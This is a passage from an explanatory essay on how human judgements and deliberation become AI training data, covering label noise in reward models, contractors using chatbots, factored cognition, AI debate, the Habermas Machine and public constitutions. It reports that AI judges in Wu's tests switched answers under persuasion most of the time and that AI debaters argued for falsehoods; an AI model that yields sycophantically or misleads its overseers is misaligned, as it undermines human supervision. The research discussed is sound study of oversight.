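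Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. People may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices, or the first session may have made low offers seem more insulting. In each case, the task changed participants' later behaviour, and a consent form that covers only the use of their data would not cover that change. A nurse might likewise return from the mock ward more careful or slower than before.

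An earlier experiment by a different team found less generosity. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, had participants choose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with a partner. An algorithm then used those choices to predict the participant's choice in a 31st round, and its prediction determined what both players earned. Participants did not become fairer when they were told that their choices would also train an algorithm for a future pair, or when they were given a later payment that depended on what that pair earned. They became fairer when there was also a 50% chance that the two players' later payments would be swapped, so that a selfish algorithm could reduce the payment of the person who had trained it.

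Klockmann and colleagues told all their participants that they were training an algorithm and varied only who would bear the consequences, so their experiment was not a failed replication. Their result still conflicts with the finding that people train an AI for strangers as carefully as for themselves. The studies used different games, which may explain the conflict. Rejecting a low offer punishes a stingy proposer, which an angry person may want to do anyway, whereas the participants who divided points had nobody to punish.

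People also adjust their behaviour to what they think an AI will favour. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied candidates for jobs and similar positions and found that they presented themselves as more analytical when an AI was assessing them, because they believed it favoured analytical people. No AI was being trained on their responses, so this is only indirect evidence about training settings. It suggests that a nurse might make her decisions sound more logical than they were if she thinks an AI will process her explanation.

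### An error or a considered view

Whether the shift towards fairness is an error again depends on what the AI is for. If a system is meant to predict how people ordinarily respond to low offers, using the trainers' answers would make it predict too many rejections. Those answers may be the better guide for a system that will make offers itself. There is a reasonable case for holding such a system to a higher standard than a person, because a stingy AI could deal with millions of people, and a participant who rejects $2 for that reason has not made a mistake.

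There is little evidence that participants reasoned this way. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool has said that people "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their usual dislike of unfair offers.

The team investigated this in three experiments that reversed the AI's role (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*). Participants again responded to offers, but the AI would learn to respond to proposals that they or other people made later. A participant who wanted money had good reason to accept low offers, since accepting them earned her a little immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that participants were relying more on intuition than on deliberation.

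The experiments are better evidence that people weren't maximising their own rewards than that they weren't thinking. Someone may think hard about an unfair offer and still reject it because she cares about more than her earnings. A quick reaction can also express a value that she would defend if asked.

In the 2023 experiments, participants also did not know how the AI would learn. If it were trained to copy their responses, a rejection would teach it to reject. If it were trained to maximise its own earnings, it would learn to offer just enough for people to accept. Participants can hardly have a considered view about what to teach the AI without knowing which method will be used. Developers could explain the method in plain words and then ask participants whether they stand by their answers.

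Some people will teach an AI to behave worse if given the chance. Treiman and colleagues cite the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately trained it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Participants cannot give informed consent to training if a developer hides it from them to get more natural behaviour. The developer can honestly measure how far knowing about training changes people's answers by dividing volunteers at random into two groups, telling one that its answers will train a system and the other that its answers won't, and keeping both promises. It can then use only half the answers for training. It should assign the conditions by person, not by question, because the persistence result suggests that the effect could carry over from one question to the next.

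### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Unlike participants in the bargaining game, who knew what they had chosen, those in Wu's study of choice blindness missed 91% of the swaps in which the AI reply they had chosen was replaced with the one they had rejected. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. The replacement appeared less than a second after the choice, without the other reply beside it or a label such as A or B.

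Wu compares this result with two older studies that also secretly switched people's choices. People who had chosen between photographs of faces missed 87% of the swaps when they happened, and people whose answers to moral questions had been reversed missed between half and two thirds of the reversals. People may remember a choice better when they care about it, which would explain the pattern, since the AI replies were unfamiliar text on subjects that participants had not picked.

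The written reasons show that failing to object did not always mean accepting the swap.

| What the participant's reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the reply she had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the reply she had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped-in reply | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

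One participant preferred a reply that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected reply, which described Lucifer himself as a planet. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate because it said he was the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

Participants clearly defended the wrong reply in about a fifth of cases. In another third, their reasons matched the original choice, perhaps because they remembered it and barely read the page. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models first sorted the reasons and people checked the results, so the category boundaries are approximate. The basic finding is more reliable because it depends only on whether someone objected.

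The 91% does not mean that the recorded preferences were wrong, since participants made their choices before the swap. It also does not measure how stable those preferences were, because nobody was asked to judge the same pair twice. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. This is more worrying for a developer, though some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

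The result casts doubt more directly on reasons that people write after choosing. A nurse who has to justify a decision she has already made may describe whatever is in front of her. Wu recommends asking people to state their criteria before they commit to a choice, and to say how confident they are. The nurses who think aloud while they work are better placed to explain their choices than someone who fills in a box afterwards, although speaking may change how they decide.

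### What random mistakes do to a reward model

Mistaken labels can come from inattention, a misclick or a software fault. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered it only by reading the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples.

The effect of random mistakes is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose again that 80% of nurses prefer reply A to reply B, but that each recorded choice has a 10% chance of being flipped. The developer records a preference for A when a nurse prefers A and there is no flip, or when she prefers B and there is one:

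0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap therefore falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.046, a loss of about a quarter. The general rule, for a flip rate f and a true share p, is:

recorded share = f + (1 − 2f) × p

Collecting more votes from nurses will not restore the gap to 1.386, because the recorded share for A will still settle at 74%. But A stays ahead at any flip rate below one half, and a developer who knows the rate can calculate A's share before any votes were flipped: (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80.

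Wu tested this on real reward models by flipping a random share of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs. The average gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped in a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% in a model with two billion. Under the formula, the gap between A and B would halve at 22%, which is between the two measured results. The models also had different designs, so it isn't clear that size made the larger one more robust.

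The usual quality check showed little of the damage. Developers often measure a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. For the small model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels, and by 4.5 points at 30%. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it can hold steady while the gaps between scores shrink.

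A developer who looks only at accuracy can also miss most of the changes in a model's preferences. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model reversed its preference on about 11% of test pairs compared with a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

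To see whether the mistakes mattered in use, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had the damaged models pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. When half the labels were flipped, the picks were no better than replies chosen at random, as expected, since such labels contain no information. Yet the damaged model gave its picks higher scores the more replies it had to choose from, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the system was improving. Because another reward model, rather than people, scored the picks, the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have found the replies.

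### When everyone makes the same mistake

Random flips are the mildest kind of error because they favour neither reply. Suppose instead that B is longer than A, and that half of the nurses who prefer A choose B because they think an AI ought to be thorough. The share choosing A falls from 80% to 40%, and the reward gap becomes ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405, so the reward model wrongly ranks B above A.

| | Recorded share for A | Inferred gap | Margin of error, 100 choices | Margin of error, 10,000 choices |
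|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 80% | 1.386 | ±8 points | ±0.8 points |
| 10% flipped at random | 74% | 1.046 | ±9 points | ±0.9 points |
| Shared lean towards the longer reply | 40% | −0.405 | ±10 points | ±1.0 points |

Collecting 100 times as many choices shrinks the margin of error in every row to a tenth of its size, but the shared lean remains, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong answer. The developer also can't detect the lean from these choices, because they would look the same if 60% of nurses really preferred B.

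A developer can make some shared errors random. Wu describes a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, though nobody mentioned position as a reason. If a developer shows reply A on the right half the time, a preference for the right no longer helps either reply. Length is harder to handle because it is part of the reply. The developer could compare replies of similar length, or ask some nurses to judge the content from summaries of equal length.

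Mistakes that cluster on difficult cases are also worse than random ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the models lost nearly all of the signal, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters are presumably least reliable when the two replies are close, so an error rate averaged over all pairs may understate the harm.

### Speed and pay

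Hurried raters probably make shared errors as well as random ones. Someone with ten seconds to compare two long replies can't check the facts in either, so she may choose the one that is longer, more confident or better laid out, and other hurried raters will tend to use the same shortcuts. There seems to be little direct evidence on how time limits affect ratings used to train AI. Treiman and colleagues gave participants unlimited time to decide, so a deadline can't explain their results.

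Pay can create time pressure even without a formal time limit. If a company pays $2 for each comparison, a rater who spends six minutes on each earns $20 an hour, while one who spends two minutes earns $60. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but a target of 30 comparisons an hour restores the pressure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who earn $150 an hour or more but remain easily replaceable. Raters in that position have reason to look fast even if nobody tells them to hurry.

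A bonus for agreeing with other raters causes a different distortion. Companies might offer one to discourage careless work, and it could help on questions with a right answer. But suppose the 30 nurses know that most of them will prefer A. The six who prefer B can then earn the bonus by voting for A. If all six do so, the developer would record 30 votes to none and lose the disagreement, which may have been the most useful part of the data.

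Hurried choices are the right data for a system that forecasts how staff act in an emergency. If the developer is building an assistant that gives advice, it could give some nurses more time and compare their choices with the hurried ones.

### Contractors who use AI to make the judgement

A contractor under pressure can also ask a chatbot to do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their places for using AI. One said it happened all the time and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

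These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they don't show how common the practice is. A count of the contractors caught doing it would leave out those who weren't caught. According to one document, a single project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, so even a small share could be many people.

If many contractors use the same chatbot, they make the same errors. Suppose 80% of contractors would choose A over B on their own, but a fifth of all contractors submit the chatbot's choice, which is always B. The recorded share for A falls to 64%, and hiring more contractors who behave the same way won't raise it. The developer also believes the judgements are independent, when a fifth of them come from one chatbot.

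The chatbot's judgement may not even be stable. Wu tested 15 language models from 2025 or earlier as judges. When told calmly that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, nine nearly always detected the mistake, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But when given a message with arguments for the other reply and a request to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. A contractor who hints at the answer she expects may therefore get a response that repeats her first impression with better reasons.

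This would particularly undermine work like Project Lily, in which OpenAI contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT and check, among other things, whether its replies flatter users too much. A judge that gives way so easily is poorly suited to spotting the same fault in another system. A contractor who pastes those conversations into an outside chatbot also passes on whatever users wrote about themselves.

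Tech Times UK describes a related danger, model collapse, in which models degrade after repeated training on AI-generated text. That research concerns the indiscriminate use of generated content, so it doesn't show that a few machine-made ratings would have the same effect. The more immediate problem is that a developer didn't get the human check it paid for.

The reported attempts to catch offenders carry their own risks. OpenAI's reviewers may not use AI detectors, which their guidelines call unreliable. Instead, they are told to judge the overall pattern of signs such as repetitive wording, too many dashes and unusually quick work. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help others avoid detection. This is understandable, but an honest contractor who writes in a second language or works fast would have no way to answer the charge.

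A fairer system would distinguish between getting help to word a judgement and delegating the judgement itself. The developer could let contractors declare any help they had and keep the answers they had help with separate. Before dismissing a contractor, it could ask her to explain a few of her past ratings, but watching her rate some new pairs would be a better test, because participants in Wu's study readily explained choices they hadn't made.

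## Deliberation as data, from isolated steps to group discussion

A developer who records only people's choices loses their good reasons, along with the ones people sometimes invent afterwards. Suppose the six nurses who preferred reply B all noticed that reply A recommends a drug the patient is allergic to, and the other 24 missed it. A developer who read the six explanations could check the patient's notes and discard A, however many nurses preferred it. The developer could also reject any other reply that recommends the drug to this patient, including replies that nobody has judged.

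A developer can record how people reach a judgement as well as the reasons they give for it. A nurse might conclude that a man with chest pain should go first, and give his low blood pressure as her reason. A record of her earlier steps might show that she first chose a crying child and changed her mind after reading the man's chart. A record of the discussion might show that a colleague had told her to read it. An assistant trained only on her conclusion could learn whom to treat first, while one trained on the fuller record might also learn to check the chart before deciding.

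Fuller records also expose her more. Her first choice was a mistake that she corrected herself, and nobody would have known about it without the recording. The discussion also contains her colleague's words. If the colleague withdraws, the developer has to delete half of the conversation, and the rest may make no sense.

### Dividing a problem into small steps

Ought, a research organisation that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, tried to make thinking easier to record by dividing it up. Its *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each with 15 minutes of their own. The copies add 25 hours of thinking. If each copy can call on 100 more, the second layer adds another 2,500 hours.

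Factored cognition means solving a difficult problem by combining many small contributions from people who mostly don't know what the whole problem is. A developer could record what people do in one small step, train a model to imitate it, and run the model thousands of times. This process is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's proposed approach to building safe AI. A developer can collect and inspect many 15-minute samples of human work far more easily than it could observe one person reflecting for years. But the approach depends on whether hard thinking can be split into pieces that make sense on their own.

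### Judging arguments about film reviews

Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, tested step-by-step evaluation on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The claim might be, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote a few supporting subclaims and backed each with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

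The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When judges saw a claim with no argument, they did no better than chance. When the full argument was divided among the judges, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right about 69% of them. Rejecting every claim would have been right for 51%.

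The acceptance rate for true claims is low partly because an argument passes only if every step does. If an argument has four sound steps and the method accepts each with 90% probability, the argument passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), assuming the errors are independent. With ten steps, it would pass 35% of the time. Longer arguments therefore need either very reliable judges or a less strict rule.

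The 69% is also optimistic, because Ought chose its rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so accuracy depended heavily on the rule. Under the most accurate rule, a step passed only if roughly the most sceptical judge rated it above 23%. Three other rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, knowing what the experiment was for, and many judges saw more than one step of the same argument. The results also did not establish that a full argument worked better than a bare claim with quotations, which reached 65%.

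One of the failures shows how judges can miss important context when they see only a fragment of a text. The false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the characters were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But that evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal, so each judge could reason well about the quotations and still reach the wrong answer.

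### Passing on unfinished work

In late 2018, Ought also had people take turns working on the same problem. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then left notes and code for the next. Ought reported that 98 people signed up and solved four of 40 puzzles, making 281 attempts over about 47 hours in total.

This is weaker evidence against dividing work than it appears, because fifteen of the puzzles received fewer than five attempts, or under 50 minutes of work, and some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone. But the records show how work goes wrong when nobody stays with it. Newcomers could spend most of their ten minutes reading what others had tried. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a single faulty line of code was never fixed. Participants did better when they used part of their turn to help the next person, for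 example by restating the problem or writing a test that would reveal mistakes.

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people, from OpenAI and similar organisations, divided questions into trees of smaller questions. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from an American college entrance test and gave participants 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least an hour or two when divided this way. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice, but was reluctant to draw conclusions about harder ones.

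### Who is responsible for a conclusion nobody saw whole

Judging a step in isolation can improve the judgement. A judge who doesn't know which conclusion a step supports can't favour the step because she likes the conclusion, and if she works alone she can't defer to a louder colleague. Examiners mark papers without names for similar reasons. But a judge who sees only one step also can't notice when the question is the wrong one to ask, as an experienced nurse might if a chart lists symptoms that don't fit together.

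It would be unfair to hold such a judge responsible for the final conclusion. In the film experiment, she was asked how likely a claim would be if its subclaims were true, and she could not check the subclaims. She is responsible for answering that question carefully. Ought could accept or reject the same claim by changing its rule, without any judge changing her mind, so whoever sets the rule is largely responsible for the result.

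Many professions divide work in this way. A laboratory technician tests a blood sample without meeting the patient, and a doctor who can look at the whole case is responsible for the diagnosis. Factored cognition is most attractive for problems too large for any one person to check, where the developer can't appoint anyone to take responsibility as the doctor does. The developer would have to take responsibility for relying on the process, and would need good evidence that the process works on problems with known answers.

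Showing a participant only fragments of a task can also prevent her from refusing work she objects to. Someone who would never help to design a surveillance system might answer 50 questions that seem harmless separately but together contribute to designing one. A developer can usually tell her the purpose of the work without showing her the other steps, because the experiment only requires that she not see those steps.

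### Debate before a human judge

Debate is another way to help people judge what they can't fully check. In this method, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. Its proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

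*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions about a long text that the debaters could read and the judges could not. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. When AI systems of that time argued instead, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between the two methods, partly because the AI was bad at defending wrong answers.

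In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which judges already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The judges gave an answer, questioned AI debaters or an AI adviser over three rounds, and answered again.

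In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar technologies. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides.

| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
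|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human speakers | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI speakers | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In both newer experiments, debate improved people's answers and a single adviser didn't, but the improvement was modest. The debate percentages in the 2026 study suggest a group of about 92 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the final 57.6% is hard to distinguish from chance. These people also started below 50%, so merely making them doubt a false belief would have raised their score. A larger pool, which adds judges who read the same kind of debate before discussing it, reached 61.3%. This is better evidence that debate led people towards the truth.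 The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

A developer might want to save money by having a weaker AI model judge the debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped one unprompted model, GPT-5.2, but made several small ones less accurate. Rahman and colleagues' results were more encouraging. In their study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

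The experiments also raise an ethical problem, because someone always argues for a falsehood. Judges who know this can still be misled, even though they haven't been deceived. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when an adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate misled judges with mainstream views less often than an adviser did. A debriefing should therefore include the correct answers here too.

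### Whether discussion improves on separate votes

Carro and colleagues also had some of the judges discuss the debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes before answering individually. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, so the discussion added nothing measurable. Combining people's separate answers by vote did better, at 62.5% with equal votes and 65.3% when confident judges counted for more, up from 43.1% and 45.8% before the debate. These votes came from reanalysing answers people had already given, so nobody in the study knew they were voting.

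Majority voting amplifies voters' tendency to be right or wrong. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 35%. The vote helped here because the debate had already moved most people toward the right answer.

Ten minutes of discussion about an obscure technology is a poor test of deliberation in general. The participants had all read the same debate and had little further information to share, whereas nurses who have worked on different wards would have more to tell each other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that discussion improves people's judgement. It also means that developers should record each person's answer before and after the discussion.

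### A system that drafts statements for the group

Accuracy can't be the only test for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether to lower the voting age. Tessler and colleagues built their statement-drafting system at Google DeepMind for such questions and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but one part of the research used a demographically representative sample that the Sortition Foundation recruited by lottery.

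Participants usually worked in groups of five and covered three questions in about an hour. Each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averaged 65 words. They ranked the system's first drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner and ranked the revised versions. Finally, they chose between the winning draft and the winning revision. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they never spoke to one another.

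Most of the selection happened before participants saw any drafts. One model generated many drafts, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them, based on the opinion that participant had written. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to select the few drafts that participants voted on.

To compare the system with people, the researchers set up 75 more groups and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the system's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their being about 20% longer. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. Groups also became less divided after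 using the system, but not when people simply exchanged opinions.

A preference of 56% to 44% over amateur mediators is useful evidence about drafting, but weaker evidence about whether the statements were right or whether participants would accept being bound by them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later review by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that maximising endorsement in much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, then combining the tables in stages so that people can inspect the statement at every level.

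Combining judgements in stages can distort the result, depending on the rule. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, each table decides by majority, and a majority of tables decides the outcome. A position with two supporters at each of two tables wins with only four supporters out of nine. With three stages, a position could win with eight supporters out of 27. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of simple majorities, which may reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

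*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. This could include many who would otherwise not take part. But the representative predicts what a person would say, and the person herself may never hear an objection or reconsider her view. A developer should therefore label the record as a prediction of her deliberation.

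### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. They planned to use these rules to train a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer replies that fit a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

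A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not track. Participants were told in the instructions that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot. On a modified version of Polis, an online platform, they voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 votes each, though the paper gives an average of 34.

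The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible, which left 275. They scored each one in a way meant to prevent a large group from overruling a small one. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and a statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the score in the example.

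The score protects a minority that votes as a bloc. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 98% support in the large group and 40% in the small one has 79% support overall but scores only 0.39. A statement with 75% support in each group scores 0.56. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is strongest for a minority that is spread across both groups. If a rule would harm people with a certain disability, who make up 5% of each group, and everyone else agrees with it, the rule scores 0.90 and passes easily.

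Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The two sets of rules shared about half their concepts, though the public's placed more weight on impartiality and accessibility.

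The public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' answers less closely than the other model's did, by two or three points for every political persuasion. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. If so, the model may have been following the public's stated wish for impartiality. Training it to copy people's opinions would have improved its score on this test but ignored that wish.

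It is harder to say how closely the model follows its rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although weighing such conflicts is much of what people do when they deliberate. People might agree both that an assistant should protect free speech and that it should put marginalised communities first, but separate votes on the two statements do not record what they would give up when the two conflict.

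### Whether deliberation gives the result authority

A developer might claim that its model has a moral right to act on certain rules because the public deliberated and chose them. The best argument for this claim is that the procedure was fair. People who disagree about values can still accept a process in which each of them had an equal say, much as voters accept an election they lost. Usually a small team of developers chooses the rules without giving the public an equal say, so even a flawed public process may have more authority.

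The invitation is the first of these. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. They cited a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter could have removed a large minority. The people excluded may still have to deal with chatbots, perhaps when they call a bank. The researchers recommend more teaching in communities that know little about AI, which would be fairer than excluding them. Chatbots also have users in many countries, and an American sample doesn't represent them. The Habermas Machine's training sample also had too few people over 65.

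The people who frame the questions also influence the answers. For the Habermas Machine, a language model generated the questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a reasonable precaution in an experiment, but some of the subjects that provoke such comments are also the ones on which minorities most need to be heard. Huang and colleagues gave participants more control by letting them write statements, although the researchers wrote 21 of the 275, including seven based on Anthropic's existing principles. They think these 21 made little difference. Their moderation had a clearer effect. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. That was technically true, but removing the proposal also prevented the public from deciding whether an AI should ever report illegal activity.

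Participants may also lack information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform people about the issue and only looks for common ground among those who are already informed. Citizens' assemblies often hear from experts before they deliberate. Without that step, a group can agree on a statement because everyone shares the same mistake.

The evidence on minority opinions is fairly encouraging. According to Tessler and colleagues' review, the Habermas Machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities more than their share. But support for the majority position grew during the deliberation. A minority's views can therefore appear prominently in a statement even as its members change sides. They may have heard good arguments, or they may have been more willing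 to yield once someone had acknowledged their view. A developer could keep a separate statement of dissent, as courts do, so that later readers know what the objection was.

Some critics think it is a mistake to seek agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet may fail to build trust or empathy, but add that privacy can make people more honest. Some agreement is useful to a developer that needs a rule by a certain date, but the developer should report how many people rejected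 the rule as well as how many endorsed it.

Finally, participants need some way to contest what others do with their words. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, they could criticise a draft but couldn't see or correct the system's predictions of how they would vote. Those predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, which would be a real improvement. But it wouldn't help someone who approved a statement as a contribution to research and later found a company citing it as public support for a product. A broad consent form might permit that use, but signing it doesn't mean the person agrees with the company's interpretation of their words.

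Suppose the thirty nurses meet to agree on rules for the assistant. Patients should take part too, because the rules will determine who waits. After training the assistant, the developer should bring the group back, show them how the assistant handles difficult cases, and ask whether this is what they meant. Someone who objects then can't remove her influence from the model, but she can withdraw her endorsement, and the developer should stop counting her among the people who approved it.

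## The isolated deliberator as a definition of human values

The nurses who agree on rules for the assistant can meet again and object to what it does. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, once proposed a procedure that doesn't include this later check. It would take one person, work out what she would conclude after thinking for far longer than anyone lives, and make that conclusion an AI's goal. Nobody has the technology to do this, but it is close to the most extreme use of deliberation as data, because one person's recorded behaviour would define what the AI should value.

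The proposal is a form of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. This spares the developer from having to write a complete list of values. An assistant told to minimise deaths on a ward might ignore pain. If it were told to do what an experienced nurse would recommend after long reflection, she could take pain into account even though the developer forgot it.

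### Christiano's proposal in steps

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. A person works in a closed setting, or box, while researchers record everything that reaches her and everything she does in response.
2. The researchers define "the person" as the simplest model that would give the same responses to the same inputs.
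3. They describe a simulated environment that is good for thinking, in which this model has a computer and a very long time to reflect.
4. Whatever the model finally reports determines the AI's utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The AI tries to bring about outcomes with high numbers.

The researchers only have to define this process, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is definite, but nobody could list all those primes, so a mathematician would have to estimate it. The AI would similarly have to estimate the person's conclusion.

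Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Specifying a person

The proposal combines two separable ideas, a way to specify a person and a way to extrapolate her judgement. The box and the model are part of the specification. According to Christiano, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this part the "crypt". Christiano later said that the box had never really been necessary, and a later version of the proposal defines the person from examples of her responses instead.

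"Simplest" could mean the shortest computer program that reproduces the record. Suppose a nurse in the mock ward treats chest pain first all 40 times she sees it. A program with that single rule reproduces this part of the record, but it can't reflect on anything. The shortest program for the whole record would be able to reflect only if the record were so varied that nothing much simpler than a mind could reproduce it. Even then, two models might match every recorded answer but disagree in their hundredth year of reflection, which no recording of a living person can include.

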